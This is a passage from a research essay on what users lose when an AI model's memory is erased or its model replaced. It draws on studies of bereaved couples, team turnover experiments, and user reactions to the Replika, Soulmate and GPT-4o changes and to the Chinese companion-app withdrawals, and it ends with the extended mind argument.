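Dementia provides another comparison because a husband with dementia stops being a reliable memory partner long before he dies. If his wife's test scores depended on his help, they should fall earlier than those of a woman whose husband was mentally sound until he died. *Spousal Caregiving and Cognitive Trajectories* (Atkinson, Jester and Haley, 2020) compared 364 people caring for a spouse with dementia with 1,649 caring for a spouse without it. It found no difference in how fast the two groups' memory declined over the four years before the spouse's death and the four years after.

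Company seems to protect widowed people's memory, but it is hard to say why. *Change in Episodic Memory with Spousal Loss* (2022) covers 2,077 Americans who lost a spouse between 1998 and 2012. Having children within ten miles and giving help to others both reduced the effect of widowhood on episodic memory, the memory for particular events. A daughter nearby might take over some of the remembering her father did, or she might just keep her mother busy and less lonely.

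Depression is the hardest of these causes to rule out. Cabaraban and colleagues repeated their analysis with a measure of depression and reached broadly the same results. But that measure came from the interview before the death, so it can't account for depression the death caused.

A deeper problem with using any of these surveys to test the 1985 predictions is that they measure general ability, typically with a task such as recalling a list of words that an interviewer has just read out. That task doesn't depend on a partner's memory, so a widow could do as well as before and still have lost everything her husband used to remember for her. None of these studies asked couples in advance who looked after which subjects, then tested the survivor on both the partner's subjects and their own. That would be a better test, because stress or depression should lower scores on both, while the loss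 of a memory partner should mainly lower scores on the partner's subjects.

### Learning the other person's job

Research on household money is more relevant, because it concerns knowledge that one partner actually left to the other. In *On a Need-to-Know Basis*, Adrian Ward and John Lynch report that new couples often choose who handles the finances for reasons other than financial knowledge, such as who does more of the other chores. The person in charge then learns new financial information. The other partner falls further behind over the years, according to UT Austin's *Gap in Financial Literacy Widens for Couples the Longer the Relationship Lasts*. Eisenberg's *Dangers Spouses Face When They're Left Out of Money Decisions* quotes Ward and Lynch's warning that such a partner, when suddenly left in charge, "may be unable to successfully navigate this domain alone."

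That would fit the predictions about lost skills and about failing to store what the other person used to. But *Aging and Strategic Learning* (Hsu, 2015), a study of American couples, suggests that people can prepare. It found that older women learn more about money as widowhood approaches, and estimated that 80% would catch up with their husbands by the time they could expect to be widowed. The husbands' mental decline did not explain this. The women seem to have started learning because they could see that they would need to, which is possible only when people can see the loss coming.

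### What carries over to the translator

In one way, an assistant whose memory has been erased is more like a spouse with dementia than one who has died. It still answers, but it no longer remembers its part of the shared history. *How Do Spouses Experience Living Alone*, a review of research on people whose partners have moved into care homes, describes how the partner who can still remember becomes solely responsible for the couple's common past. Showing the other partner old photographs often doesn't help. The translator is better off in this respect because she can paste an old file into the chat and the assistant will use it at once.

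The prediction about **lost access** applies almost unchanged to the translator. She might not miss the reason for using "chief executive" until somebody questioned the term. Her position is still easier than a widow's, because much of the assistant's information also exists elsewhere. The Hamburg firm can repeat its rule about "must", and her finished translations contain most of her terms, but the profile the assistant inferred isn't recorded anywhere else.

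**Failing to start storing** also carries over, and it matters most when the assistant has stopped saving anything new. If her memory feature is off and she doesn't know it, she will keep mentioning clients' wishes in the chat without writing them down, and the loss will grow each week. If the feature is still on and only the old contents are gone, the assistant will start a new record and this part of the damage will stay small.

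The comparison with bereavement partly holds for **lost skills**. The model can still draft and edit as well as before, but the user may lack a skill of her own. Someone who has left terminology to an assistant for two years may never have learned to keep a glossary in order, much as a partner who leaves the money to someone else doesn't learn about interest rates.

The prediction about **one's own memories** applies only narrowly. Lulu was in British Columbia with Rudy, but the assistant was never at the translator's meetings in Zurich, so losing it shouldn't make those meetings harder to recall. The assistant was part of the setting for decisions she made in the chat. If the transcripts survive, rereading one might bring back the rest of her reasoning. The older couples' gains came from decades of living through the same events, so their results don't show how strong a cue two years of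 chat would be.

**Indecision** is the weakest parallel. She can discuss a difficult clause with the same assistant, or a competitor's, a minute after the erasure if she explains the background again. None of the bereavement studies here measured indecision, so they offer little that applies to her case.

That leaves the **areas of experience that slip away unnoticed**. Her assistant might have reminded her each autumn that the museum revises its house style, and without the reminder she may not think of it. Nobody has shown that this happens to widowed people, and it would be difficult to show because they can't list what no longer occurs to them. It would be easier to study with an assistant, because researchers could compare an export made before the erasure with what the user can name afterwards.

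A widow knows that her husband has died, so she realizes at once that she can't ask him about the insurance. The translator is worse off in this important respect, because she may get no such signal and will then go on relying on an outdated directory. She also may not be upset, so a provider can't rely on complaints to find out who has lost something.

The provider therefore has to tell the user about a loss soon, while backups or old transcripts still exist. It should also specify what kinds of information were lost and from which period, because "Some memories may be missing" would leave her searching for gaps she cannot see. If the provider plans the change, it should warn her beforehand so that, like the women in Hsu's study, she can take over the knowledge while its holder is still available.

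Export has to happen before the loss for the same reason. Once the memory is gone, she can ask only for the items she remembers, which are the ones she needs least help with. A complete copy would also include the entries she has forgotten or never knew about.

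## What team turnover shows about replacing a memory partner

When an assistant changes, a replacement usually takes over at once, either a newer model from the same provider or a competitor's product that has received a summary of the old record. This is like turnover in a work team, where a member leaves and a newcomer takes over the job without knowing what the predecessor knew. Bereavement is a weaker comparison because it leaves the partner's place empty. Turnover is also easier to study, because researchers can replace team members at random and measure the effect on the work.

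### The radio experiments

In *Group Versus Individual Training and Group Performance*, Liang, Moreland and Argote (1995) asked 90 business students, in groups of three, to build the AM part of a radio from a kit with dozens of components. Half of the groups trained together. In the other half, each member trained alone and joined their group only at the test a week later. All the students saw the same 15-minute demonstration and had up to 30 minutes to practise. At the test, each group wrote down what it remembered of the procedure and then had half an hour to build a radio without notes.

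Moreland, Argote and Krishnan (1998) found in *Training People to Work in Groups* that groups that had trained together remembered more of the procedure and made about 60% fewer errors than groups that had not, though they were no faster. On video, the groups that trained together also showed more of the three usual signs of transactive memory (specialisation, credibility and coordination). Once the researchers controlled for these signs, the type of training no longer made a significant difference.

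The researchers ran a second experiment with 186 students to test whether those groups had simply learned how to work in a group or felt more like a team. They added two arrangements. Some students trained alone and then did a team-building exercise. Others trained in groups, but the researchers then reshuffled them so that nobody took the test with a former training partner. The groups that stayed together again did best, with about half as many errors as groups whose members had trained apart. The reshuffled groups did no better or worse than people who had trained alone, so their practice at group work had not carried over to new partners.

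A third experiment helps explain why the damage was limited. The researchers told 78 students that they would build radios in groups, then tested each one alone. Those who had trained together had more detailed and accurate beliefs about who was good at what, but they built radios about as well as those who had trained apart. Everyone had learned most of the task. Moreland and colleagues suggest that such redundancy may make turnover "harmful, but not deadly".

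The translator has much less redundancy to fall back on, because she never learned her 600 pairs of terms. The reshuffled groups lost little more than the use of their directories, so the experiment measures only part of what she could lose. Reshuffling replaced two thirds of each group within a week, which is extreme turnover for a workplace. American manufacturers lost less than 2% of their workers in an average month between 1948 and 1981. But a change of model is more extreme still, because it replaces a user's only partner overnight.

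### When most of the group stays

The students in the reshuffled groups could see that their old arrangement had ended, but a user with a new assistant may not, because her own situation and habits haven't changed. Lewis, Belliveau and colleagues (2007) studied something closer to her case in *Group cognition, membership change, and performance*. In their laboratory experiment, groups developed a transactive memory for an assembly task, and then some groups had one member replaced. These groups performed worse than both the groups that kept all their members and the groups whose membership changed completely.

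Although the remaining members already knew each other, they did worse than strangers because they kept the old division of labour and expected the newcomer to fill the predecessor's part in it. Suppose Anna, Ben and Carl build radios together and Carl remembers the wiring. Dora, who knows a lot about components and little about wiring, replaces him. Three strangers would have to ask who could do what, but Anna and Ben leave the wiring to Dora because it was Carl's job, and they don't ask her about components because Anna looks after those.

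Anna and Ben have an outdated directory, one that still credits knowledge to someone who has left or to a successor who never had it. It can do more harm than having none, because it stops people from asking. Lewis and Herndon report that the groups' poor results came more from errors in storing and retrieving knowledge than from gaps in the knowledge itself.

The remedy was simple. When the researchers coached some of the groups to pause and reflect on what their members knew, the harm disappeared, and these groups did better than groups that had lost nobody.

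*The Influence of Communication Networks and Turnover on Transactive Memory Systems* (Kush, 2016) reports a later experiment with 68 three-person groups that built electronic circuits. Turnover harmed groups with a weak transactive memory more than groups with a strong one, unless the weak groups' members changed roles, in which case they did well. Kush had expected strong groups to suffer more, since their members depended on each other more. Knowing who can do what may help people reassign the work after a change, provided they realise that it needs reassigning. So a long and close partnership with an old assistant doesn't necessarily make the change to a new one harder. In both experiments, reconsidering who did what helped at least some of the groups.

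### Who talks to the newcomer

Argote, Aven and Kush (2018), in *The Effects of Communication Networks and Turnover on Transactive Memory*, tested whether the harm from turnover depends on who communicates with whom. They formed 109 groups of four, whose members worked in separate rooms and could communicate only by instant message. In some groups all members could message each other directly, while in the others every message went through one central member. Each person received information about a different part of an unfamiliar programming tool, and the group practised using the tool for half an hour.

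The researchers then replaced one randomly chosen member in 67 of the groups. Each newcomer had received the same training and specialised information as the person who left, and so was an unusually good replacement. The groups had 30 minutes to write a program and five minutes to think of improvements to it. The first two rows below are sums of coefficients from the paper's regression models, and the last row gives average scores on a questionnaire about transactive memory.

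| Effect of turnover | Everyone can write to everyone | All messages go through one member |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the program | 0.72 more | 1.59 fewer |
| Ideas for improvement | 1.28 fewer | 1.36 more |
| Transactive memory score | 52.4, against 55.1 without turnover | 52.9, against 50.9 without turnover |

These differences are large relative to the average of about two errors per group. The rise in errors in groups where everyone could write to everyone could have been due to chance, but the contrast between the two kinds of group was statistically significant. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a group can benefit from a newcomer than that turnover harms groups with open communication.

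The centralised groups exchanged more messages per channel and sent a larger share of them to the newcomer, partly because the layout limited whom members could message. In groups where everyone could message everyone, old members could bypass the newcomer. In one such group, a member told another that the new person was doing things at random. In a centralised group where the newcomer took the central position, an old member explained the job to them: "you [perform] as a communicator for the group". Losing the central member did no more damage than losing one of the others.

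A user communicates with an assistant through a single channel, so she can't bypass a new assistant. But she can tell it very little, and persistent memory encourages this because its purpose is to save her from explaining things. After a replacement, she needs to explain more than usual for a while. Unlike the centralised groups, which were forced to do this, she has to choose to.

### Gains that come later

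Newcomers can also leave a team better off. *The Team Causes and Consequences of Team Membership Change* (Li and van Knippenberg, 2021) reviewed 133 empirical studies going back to 1948. In these studies, a change of members generally disrupts coordination and transactive memory at first, but can improve performance once the team has adapted. Whether performance improves depends partly on how large the change is, how much communication the work requires and how the team's knowledge and skills differ afterwards.

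The last condition often favours a new assistant, because newer models tend to be more capable. A new assistant may also disrupt habits that are no longer useful. Lewis and Herndon cite an argument by Skilton and Dooley that people who collaborate repeatedly can settle too quickly on poor solutions to creative tasks. A new assistant with no record of "the Basel treatment" might leave the footnotes where they were, and the translator might find that the client now prefers them there. A perfect copy of the old memory would have preserved the habit. But she can judge whether to drop it only if she still knows why she adopted it, which is an argument for transferring the reasons along with the rules.

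### A ship without its gyrocompass

Turnover research is about people leaving. Hutchins, whose cockpit study treated the crew and instruments as a single memory system, also described what happens when a tool is missing.

A navigation team near land fixes the ship's position by sighting landmarks. Two crew members read off the bearings, using a scale driven by the gyrocompass, which points to true north. A plotter draws the bearings on a chart, and the ship is where the lines cross. The team repeats this every few minutes. Hutchins (1991), in *Organizing Work by Adaptation*, tells how a large ship lost its gyrocompass in an engineering breakdown while entering a harbour. Without one, a crew can measure a landmark's direction only relative to the ship's bow and has to calculate the rest:

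$$\text{true bearing} = \text{relative bearing} + \text{compass heading} + \text{deviation} + \text{variation}$$

The heading comes from a magnetic compass. Deviation corrects for the ship's own magnetism, and variation corrects for the difference between magnetic north and true north. The crew now had to do arithmetic for every bearing, work that an instrument had previously done for them.

After what Hutchins calls a "rather chaotic search", the team settled into a stable new way of working that looked as if a designer might have planned it. Some of it came from conscious reflection, but the division of mental work arose as individuals adapted to what their own part of the task seemed to require. In his account, the team was already using the solution before any of them recognised it as one.

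The translator might recover in the same unplanned way. After a few bad drafts she might start pasting a list of client rules into every chat, and a month later that would be her system. But the crew had two advantages that she lacks. AcaWiki's *The technology of team navigation*, a summary of another of Hutchins's papers, attributes the robustness of such teams to overlapping knowledge. Crew members understand each other's jobs because they work in different positions over time, whereas she has never done the assistant's job. The crew also find out quickly when something is wrong, because three lines that should meet at a point form a large triangle on the chart, while a wrong term in a contract doesn't stand out.

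### How an outdated directory causes errors

The translator's provider might retire the model and give its successor access to the same memory, or she might move to another provider and import a summary of the old assistant's memory. The table shows what would probably happen to the things she relies on in each case.

| What she relies on | New model, old memory | New provider, imported summary |
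|---|---|---|
| Hamburg's rule about "must" | Still there | Probably there, perhaps without the firm's name |
| The glossary | Still in the transcripts | Missing, unless she moves it separately |
| The reason for "chief executive" | Still in the transcripts | Probably missing, and perhaps the exception with it |
| Doubtful passages first | The preference remains, but the model may find different passages doubtful | Perhaps a general remark about her working style |
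| "The Basel treatment" | The three edits remain, but the model may take them further or less far | The name may survive without the edits |

When the model changes, her directory of what information the assistant has stays largely correct, but her knowledge of how it behaves goes out of date. Suppose the old model marked every doubtful term, and she learned to check only those. The new model uses the same glossary but marks fewer terms. She still assumes unmarked terms are safe, so she doesn't check some passages that now need checking. Although no memory has been lost, she is treating the new model as Anna and Ben treated Dora.

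The imported summary causes a different mistake. Suppose she pastes in a contract for the client with the American parent company and asks for "the usual terms". According to the summary, she translates *Geschäftsführer* as "managing director", which is true for most of her clients. The new assistant follows the summary and produces a fluent draft. She remembers that "the assistant knows about this client", so she doesn't mention the exception or check the draft for it, and the wrong title goes to the client.

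An assistant with no memory would have been safer for this job, because she would have explained the client from the beginning. Lewis and colleagues similarly found that a partial change can do more harm than a complete one. Nobody appears to have tested this with assistants, and starting without memory would take her more time on every job where the summary is right. She is better off importing the summary and treating it as incomplete.

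### What a good handover would contain

Moreland and colleagues point out that after turnover, the people who remain have to replace the knowledge they lost, and the newcomer has to learn what the others know. A handover between assistants should therefore inform the user as well as the new assistant.

The handover to a new assistant should include the full text wherever exact wording matters, the glossary as a file, and each exception with its client and reason. Shared shorthand needs more work. Argote and Ren (2012), in *Transactive Memory Systems: A Microfoundation of Dynamic Capabilities*, note that organisations suffer less from turnover when they rely on routines, because a routine specifies the steps regardless of who performs them. The translator could turn "the Basel treatment" into a routine by writing down the three edits and how far to take each. Some of it will be hard to describe,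 and Argote and Ren say that tacit knowledge likewise makes it hard to find a newcomer who exactly fits the place of the person who left. A few pages of a Basel report before and after editing would convey some of what the written steps leave out.

The most useful item for the user is a new directory, a short list of the subjects the old assistant held, the period each one covers, and what was not transferred. Such a list could help considerably even by itself. Kush cites research by Moreland and Myaskovsky showing that groups can develop an effective transactive memory when someone simply tells them about each other's knowledge and skills. When only the model changes, part of the list has to come from the provider, because only the provider can compare the two models across many users. A note that the new model marks fewer uncertain terms than its predecessor would be more useful to the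 translator than a general announcement that the new model is better.

She should then stop to think before the first real job, as Lewis and colleagues coached their groups to do. For each subject on the list, she needs to know whether the new assistant has that knowledge and who will keep it from now on. She can check her answers by giving the assistant a contract she translated last year and comparing its translation with the one she delivered. If she picks the right client, she will catch "managing director" before anyone else sees it. Advance notice would also help. Moreland and colleagues thought that groups could prepare for expected turnover, perhaps by building members' knowledge into their routines.

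### Where the comparison with colleagues fails

A new colleague might need weeks to read two years of correspondence and would forget much of it. A model can read the whole glossary and a file of client notes before its first answer, and read them again the next day. It also doesn't have to win acceptance from the people already there. If the record is complete and fits in the context window, a new assistant can do its side of the learning in seconds, so it will probably catch up faster than studies of human teams suggest.

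In other ways, these experiments may make replacement look too easy. The students had practised together for about half an hour, not worked together for two years. A new colleague who doesn't know which title a client prefers can also ask a coworker or phone the person who left, whereas a language model may just guess.

Reading the record also updates only the new assistant. The translator still expects what the old assistant taught her to expect, and unless someone tells her what has changed, she will correct her directory only as it leads her into mistakes.

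## What users report when an assistant changes or disappears

Since 2023, several AI products have changed or closed while people were relying on them, and researchers have collected what those people wrote about it. These accounts are more direct evidence than studies of couples or teams. Most come from users of AI companions, chatbots that people talk to as a friend or partner, and far fewer come from people who use an assistant for work, like the translator.

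### Information, manner and relationship

Users who say an assistant isn't the same any more may be missing stored information, a familiar manner or a relationship. One way to tell these losses apart is to ask what would fix them. If a translator loses her glossary, a complete copy restores it, and any competent model can use it. If a new model doesn't flag doubtful passages the way the old one did, a copy of the record may not help, because manner depends partly on the model.

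A relationship is harder to restore than a chat history. Suppose a user regularly talked to the assistant about her father after his stroke. A replacement could have every word of those chats and the same gentle tone, and she might still feel that she was talking to someone else.

The boundary between an assistant's memory and its manner is not sharp, because its manner includes when it brings up what it remembers. In interviews for *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), users of companion apps described memories that were accurate but came up at the wrong time. One companion interrupted a life-or-death scene in a role-play to soothe a fear of thunder that it had on record.

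### Replika and Soulmate in 2023

Replika, a companion app, let paying subscribers engage in erotic role-play. On February 3, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. The company then removed erotic role-play worldwide, and companions that had flirted back now answered "let's change the subject". Users kept their accounts and companions, but *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) records that they described the companions' manner as "cold", "hollow" and "lobotomized".

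*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) compared 12,793 posts from Replika communities on Reddit before and after the change. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, and positive posts from 24 to 60. In total, posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, still under 1% of all posts. The researchers also read 100 posts that their software had classified as sad. Of these, 65 did express sadness, and 40 linked it to having lost the companion altogether, although the companion was still there.

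De Freitas and colleagues use the term "identity discontinuity" for the sense that a companion is no longer the same one. According to the review *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, a survey taken soon after Replika changed its chatbot found that users who perceived more discontinuity reported more mourning and worse mental health. In March 2023, Replika let users who had joined before February go back to the old version.

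Posts can't show what caused the mourning, so the researchers also ran experiments in which users of companion apps imagined an update. In the first, with 320 users, some read that their companion had turned cold and rejected them but otherwise thought and acted as before. They rated their mourning at 51 on a 100-point scale, compared with 8 for users who read that nothing had changed. An option to return to the old version lowered the first group's rating to 39. But it raised the rating to 16 among users whose companion had not changed, perhaps because it made them suspect a hidden difference.

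The second experiment tested improvements to the companion with 302 users. Mourning averaged 14 with no change, 21 when the companion became better at understanding language, and 40 when it could talk with over 8,000 other users at once and be in love with over 600 of them. That last scenario did not take away the companion's memory or make it less kind, so it is the best evidence here that people can mourn a relationship while information and manner stay the same, though some participants may have imagined getting less attention.

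Neither experiment varied memory, so neither tested whether a colder companion hurts users more than a forgetful one. De Freitas and colleagues cite earlier psychological research that suggests it would, in which people judged a change in someone's morals or personality to be more disruptive to identity than a loss of memories.

When the companion app Soulmate closed later in 2023, users lost the information their companions held, the companions' manner and the companions themselves. They had learned of the closure only a few days ahead. Jaime Banks, a researcher at Syracuse University, saw users discussing it online and obtained ethics approval for a study within about 24 hours, according to Scientific American. *Deletion, departure, death* (Banks, 2024) reports how 58 users answered open questions in the days around the shutdown. Most described the loss as a literal or metaphorical death.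 One user, quoted by Syracuse University's *ai at ischool*, wrote, "She is dead along with the family we created". Most also tried to save their companion's persona and recreate it on another platform, often with the companion's help, apparently hoping that at least part of it could survive the move.

### The removal of GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days the company brought the model back as an option. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT permanently on February 13, 2026, with about two weeks' notice. ChatGPT remained available throughout, and retiring a model does not in itself delete stored memory. The case therefore comes close to showing what people miss when they lose a model but keep their stored memory.

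In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from nine days in August 2025. Two researchers coded every post. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and about 13% described dependence on it for work or other practical purposes. More than half did not fit any of the study's ten codes. One user had named the assistant Rui and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

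The practical complaints are closer to the translator's situation. People had spent months learning the model's quirks and how to phrase requests, and one creative professional called its sudden removal "a huge blow to business". They mostly describe losing their own knowledge of how the model behaved, which went out of date overnight.

Lai also found anger about how OpenAI had made the change. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were more likely than others to demand rights or a say in decisions (27.7% against 14.9%), but their use of grief language did not clearly differ. Some of the protest may therefore have come from people who objected to having the change forced on them more than they missed the model.

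A larger study, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), also covers the final retirement. Wu collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026 and classified them with GPT-4o mini, a small language model. Of the posts clear enough to classify, 22,879 gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o. A post could count under two reasons.

| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason |
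|---|---|
| Trust and the continuity of a relationship | 36.7% |
| Style of interaction and quality of responses | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.2% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28.2% |
| Wider social or ethical value | 25.2% |
| Personalised support and shared history | 11.4% |

The first two rows roughly match relationship and manner. The last row comes nearest to stored information, but it also includes practical help and settled ways of working together, and 63% of the posts in that row also gave the relationship as a reason. Retiring a model had not taken stored information away, and a campaign to bring a model back naturally attracts people who miss what the model itself supplied, so the table does not show that users care little about stored information.

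Users may also feel a change in manner that a rating scale misses. Many called GPT-4o's successors "cold" or "robotic". *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested that complaint across generations of the model and found no change in empathy. Users may still have noticed a real difference, since replies that score equally for empathy can differ in rhythm, humour or willingness to play along.

Some users kept the service but still regarded their old partner as gone. Sixth Tone, a news site that covers China, reports that one woman held a funeral for GPT-4o, which she called her digital husband, on the day of its retirement. She had reluctantly subscribed to its successor and given the new model a different name. She said GPT-4o had asked her to think of the successor as their child.

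Other users are attached to a character that doesn't depend on any one model. A participant in *Before Bringing It Up* had been attached to a single invented character for six or seven years, and had used Character.AI, ChatGPT and Kimi before the current app. Users can therefore lose different things in the same technical change. Lai, summarising Banks, notes a similar split among Soulmate's users. Those who saw their companion as portable tried to recreate it, while those who saw it as bound to the app mourned an irrevocable death.

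### The 2026 withdrawals in China

In April 2026 five Chinese state agencies issued rules on AI services that simulate human personality and offer sustained emotional interaction. The rules took effect on July 15. Sixth Tone reports that on the same day Alibaba's Qwen shut down its companion features, and ByteDance's Doubao gave users three months to move their characters to a sister app, Maoxiang, before they were permanently deleted. Many users still had a record of their companion after losing the service that produced it.

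In *When AI Companions Disappear*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 89 threads on the Chinese platform RedNote about the withdrawals, with some 3,400 comments and replies. To protect privacy, they paraphrased what users had written.

In these accounts, a companion's information, manner and relationship with the user did not always carry over together. One user's transferred companion no longer seemed aware of their shared past and referred to events that had never happened. Another user's companion still used loving words, but without the old warmth. A third user wrote that copying the memories and the character would not make it the same companion. Other users reported successful moves. One found that details from earlier conversations were still available and that they could talk with the companion as naturally as before. Another rebuilt a companion from its character, a model and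 their shared memories, and felt that it had come back.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that having the records is different from talking to a companion that can draw on them. A transfer could fail because the new app stored the history but did not retrieve it, because a different model interpreted the same character description differently, or because the new app never sent the first message. Users could fix some of this by rewriting prompts and reformatting old chats, but that took skill and equipment, and one person who was advised to rebuild a companion locally replied that they had no computer.

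The study shows what kinds of loss occur but not how common they are, because the researchers chose threads for variety and 31 of the 120 posts they selected had disappeared before they could collect the discussions.

### When the companion stays but the record goes

Few documented cases involve lost information alone. *Understanding the Benefits and Challenges of Using Large Language Model-based Conversational Agents* (2023) describes Replika users whose companions forgot their preferences, hobbies or names. Some were amused, including one whose companion had recorded "You are a human". Others found it disheartening, especially if they were trying to become closer to the companion, and one complained of being called by the wrong name, Gihoh. Missing information can therefore damage a relationship too, though users in these accounts complained about forgetfulness and did not grieve as if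 they had lost the companion.

More recently, the companion app Chai experimented with showing users only the last 14 days of their chats. The companions stayed, but users objected that they needed to revisit and resume older conversations.

Chai's experiment is one of 30 changes and closures between February 2023 and May 2026 that Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compiled in *Disrupted Companionship*. For 19 of them, the researchers analysed about seven million Reddit posts and comments, from 90 days before each event to 14 days after. They used forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to account for wider trends. Expressions of anxiety, stress, suicidal thoughts and grief rose immediately after the events. Several of these rises were larger when the change removed or restricted something that supported the relationship, and when the provider offered little help with the transition.

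This is the strongest before-and-after evidence available, but it has limits. The study included an event only if users had completely lost access to the companion or if there was already a documented negative reaction, so the results can't show how often changes upset people. The results also describe whole forums, where posts may sound more distressed because upset people have joined or calmer ones have stopped posting. Because the study groups Chai's limit on old chats with message caps and restrictions on minors, it does not isolate the effect of losing a chat record.

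### What users think an assistant remembers

People can miss stored information only if they know or believe that the assistant had it. *AI Never Forgets* (Chen, Molina and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 20 ChatGPT users about its memory. Participants saw it as different from human memory because it did not forget, was detailed and accurate, and had no emotions. Most were unpleasantly surprised when they learned what ChatGPT had remembered about them. Participants wanted memory to be easier to see and control.

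*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* also found that ChatGPT saves most entries without a request from the user. This may explain part of the surprise, since people have little reason to expect an entry they don't remember asking for.

Some users interviewed for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) mistakenly believed that an assistant's memory lasted only for a single conversation. They would open a new chat to clear a bad instruction, which doesn't work if the software has saved it to long-term memory.

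Both beliefs give users a wrong idea of what the assistant remembers. Users who think it never forgets see no reason to keep a copy, and those who think it forgets everything when a chat ends won't know there is anything to export before they close an account. A user may even make both mistakes, dismayed by how much the assistant knows about her family but sure that it still remembers a rule about a client that it has dropped. The interviews were small and focused more on privacy than on loss, so they don't show how common each mistake is.

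### The comparison that would separate them

Most of these studies rely on people who chose to post. A user who feels bereaved has a reason to post under a hashtag, while someone who has lost a glossary is more likely to contact customer support or start retyping it. Users who haven't noticed a loss don't post about it. Few researchers measured the same people before and after these events, because there was little warning. Banks reached some users before their app closed, but those users already knew it was closing.

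The other difficulty is that several things tend to change together. Soulmate's closure removed everything, and many of the Chinese users changed provider, model and memory system at once. A controlled experiment could vary the model and the memory separately. After the provider had backed up their data, existing users who agreed to a temporary change would be randomly assigned to one of four groups.

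| | Memory kept | Memory erased |
|---|---|---|
| **Same model** | No change, for comparison | Shows the effect of losing stored information |
| **New model** | Shows the effect of a new manner | Shows the effect of losing both |

An assistant can lose its persona while keeping its memory. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) investigates an AI agent called Paul that stopped behaving as Paul while still remembering that it had been Paul. The researchers reproduced the fault by varying whether the software repeated Paul's persona instructions at every turn or gave them only at the start of a session.

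Before an assistant's memory is erased or its model is replaced, a study could ask users to list what they think it knows, do some of their usual tasks with it and rate how close they feel to it. Afterwards, they would repeat the tasks and ratings and answer questions about mourning. Including people who use assistants for work would fill the largest gap in the evidence. If erasing the memory mainly damaged their work, a good export of that memory would repair most of the harm. If a new model did more damage even with the memory intact, these users would need access to the old model or time to learn the new one.

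Studying the relationship requires another comparison, because the relationship depends partly on what the user believes. Participants could agree in advance that they might not learn until the end whether the model had changed, and the researchers would then tell half of each group at the start. If participants who knew they had a new model mourned more than those who had it without knowing, the difference would come from the belief that they were dealing with someone else. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, merely offering a way back to the old companion doubled mourning among people whose companion hadn't changed.

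Even this design would not perfectly separate the effects of memory from those of manner. A new model that reads two years of transcripts may pick up some of the old model's habits, and erasing the memory also removes notes about style, such as the translator's wish to see doubtful passages first. The researchers could add a group in which they erase facts about the user but keep the notes about style.

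## Whether losing an assistant's memory is losing part of one's mind

Many users in the previous section mourned an assistant as if someone else had died. *The Memory Wars* (2025), a paper on competition over AI memory, predicts that changing assistants will instead feel "like losing a part of oneself". Some philosophers think this could be literally true. If they are right, erasing the translator's glossary may be more like injuring her than breaking her laptop.

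### Otto's notebook

The idea that a mind can extend beyond the brain comes from the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*. Their first example is Tetris, a video game in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape by 90 degrees on the screen takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, while turning it mentally takes about 1,000. Players press the button partly to find out whether a shape will fit. We would call this thinking if it happened in the brain, so Clark and Chalmers see no reason to call it something else when it happens on a screen.

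Clark and Chalmers then apply the same reasoning to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere. He hears about the exhibition, looks up the address in his notebook, and walks to 53rd Street too. Inga believed that the museum was there before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto did as well, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. If we said that Otto believed only that the address was in his notebook, every explanation of his behaviour would need an extra step about the notebook, though nobody explains Inga's behaviour by her beliefs about her memory.

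According to the extended mind thesis, then, an outside object can be part of a person's mind if it plays the right role. Otto's notebook is a clear case because it meets four conditions:

1. Constant availability: when the notebook would be relevant, he rarely acts without consulting it.
2. Easy access: he can get at the information without difficulty.
3. Automatic trust: he accepts what he finds there.
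4. Earlier endorsement: he consciously accepted the information in the past, and it is in the notebook for that reason.

Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether belief requires earlier endorsement, because people might acquire beliefs subliminally or through tampering. They also thought another person, such as a spouse or secretary, could serve the same role as the notebook. In that case, Lulu's memory might hold some of Rudy's beliefs.

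### The argument for a special wrong

Near the end of the paper, Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes matter morally as much as interfering with the person. Chalmers later wrote that if the thesis is right, stealing his phone is "more akin to assault" than to theft, a remark quoted in Autonomy's *The ethics of extension*. Applied to an assistant, the argument runs:

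1. Some stores of information outside the body are part of a person's mind.
2. Damaging part of a person's mind wrongs that person in a special way.
3. An assistant's memory can be such a store.
4. Therefore, erasing an assistant's memory can be more than damage to property.

J. Adam Carter and S. Orestis Palermos, in *The Ethics of Extended Cognition* (2016), defend a similar argument about laptops and phones. They support the idea of a special wrong with a UK legal precedent under which bodily injury may include injury to the parts of the body "responsible for his mental and other faculties". They read this as leaving open the possibility that a part's function matters, regardless of its material. If a laptop does some of a person's remembering, intentionally compromising it plausibly counts as personal assault.

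Carter and Palermos describe a hacker whose malware disables two laptops. One is brand new. The owner of the other has spent two years arranging its folders, shortcuts and settings until he can work on it fluently. They conclude that only the second owner is the victim of an assault, because only his laptop had become part of how he thinks. After two years with her assistant, the translator is in much the same position.

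But a laptop's owner can replace it and restore its contents from a backup. Carter and Palermos accept that this may take only a few hours with current machines. They reply that restoring from a backup moves the problem online, because the personal part is now in the account and the backup, and that the companies holding these may owe users more than people have assumed. An assistant's memory is already online, and users often have no second copy under their control.

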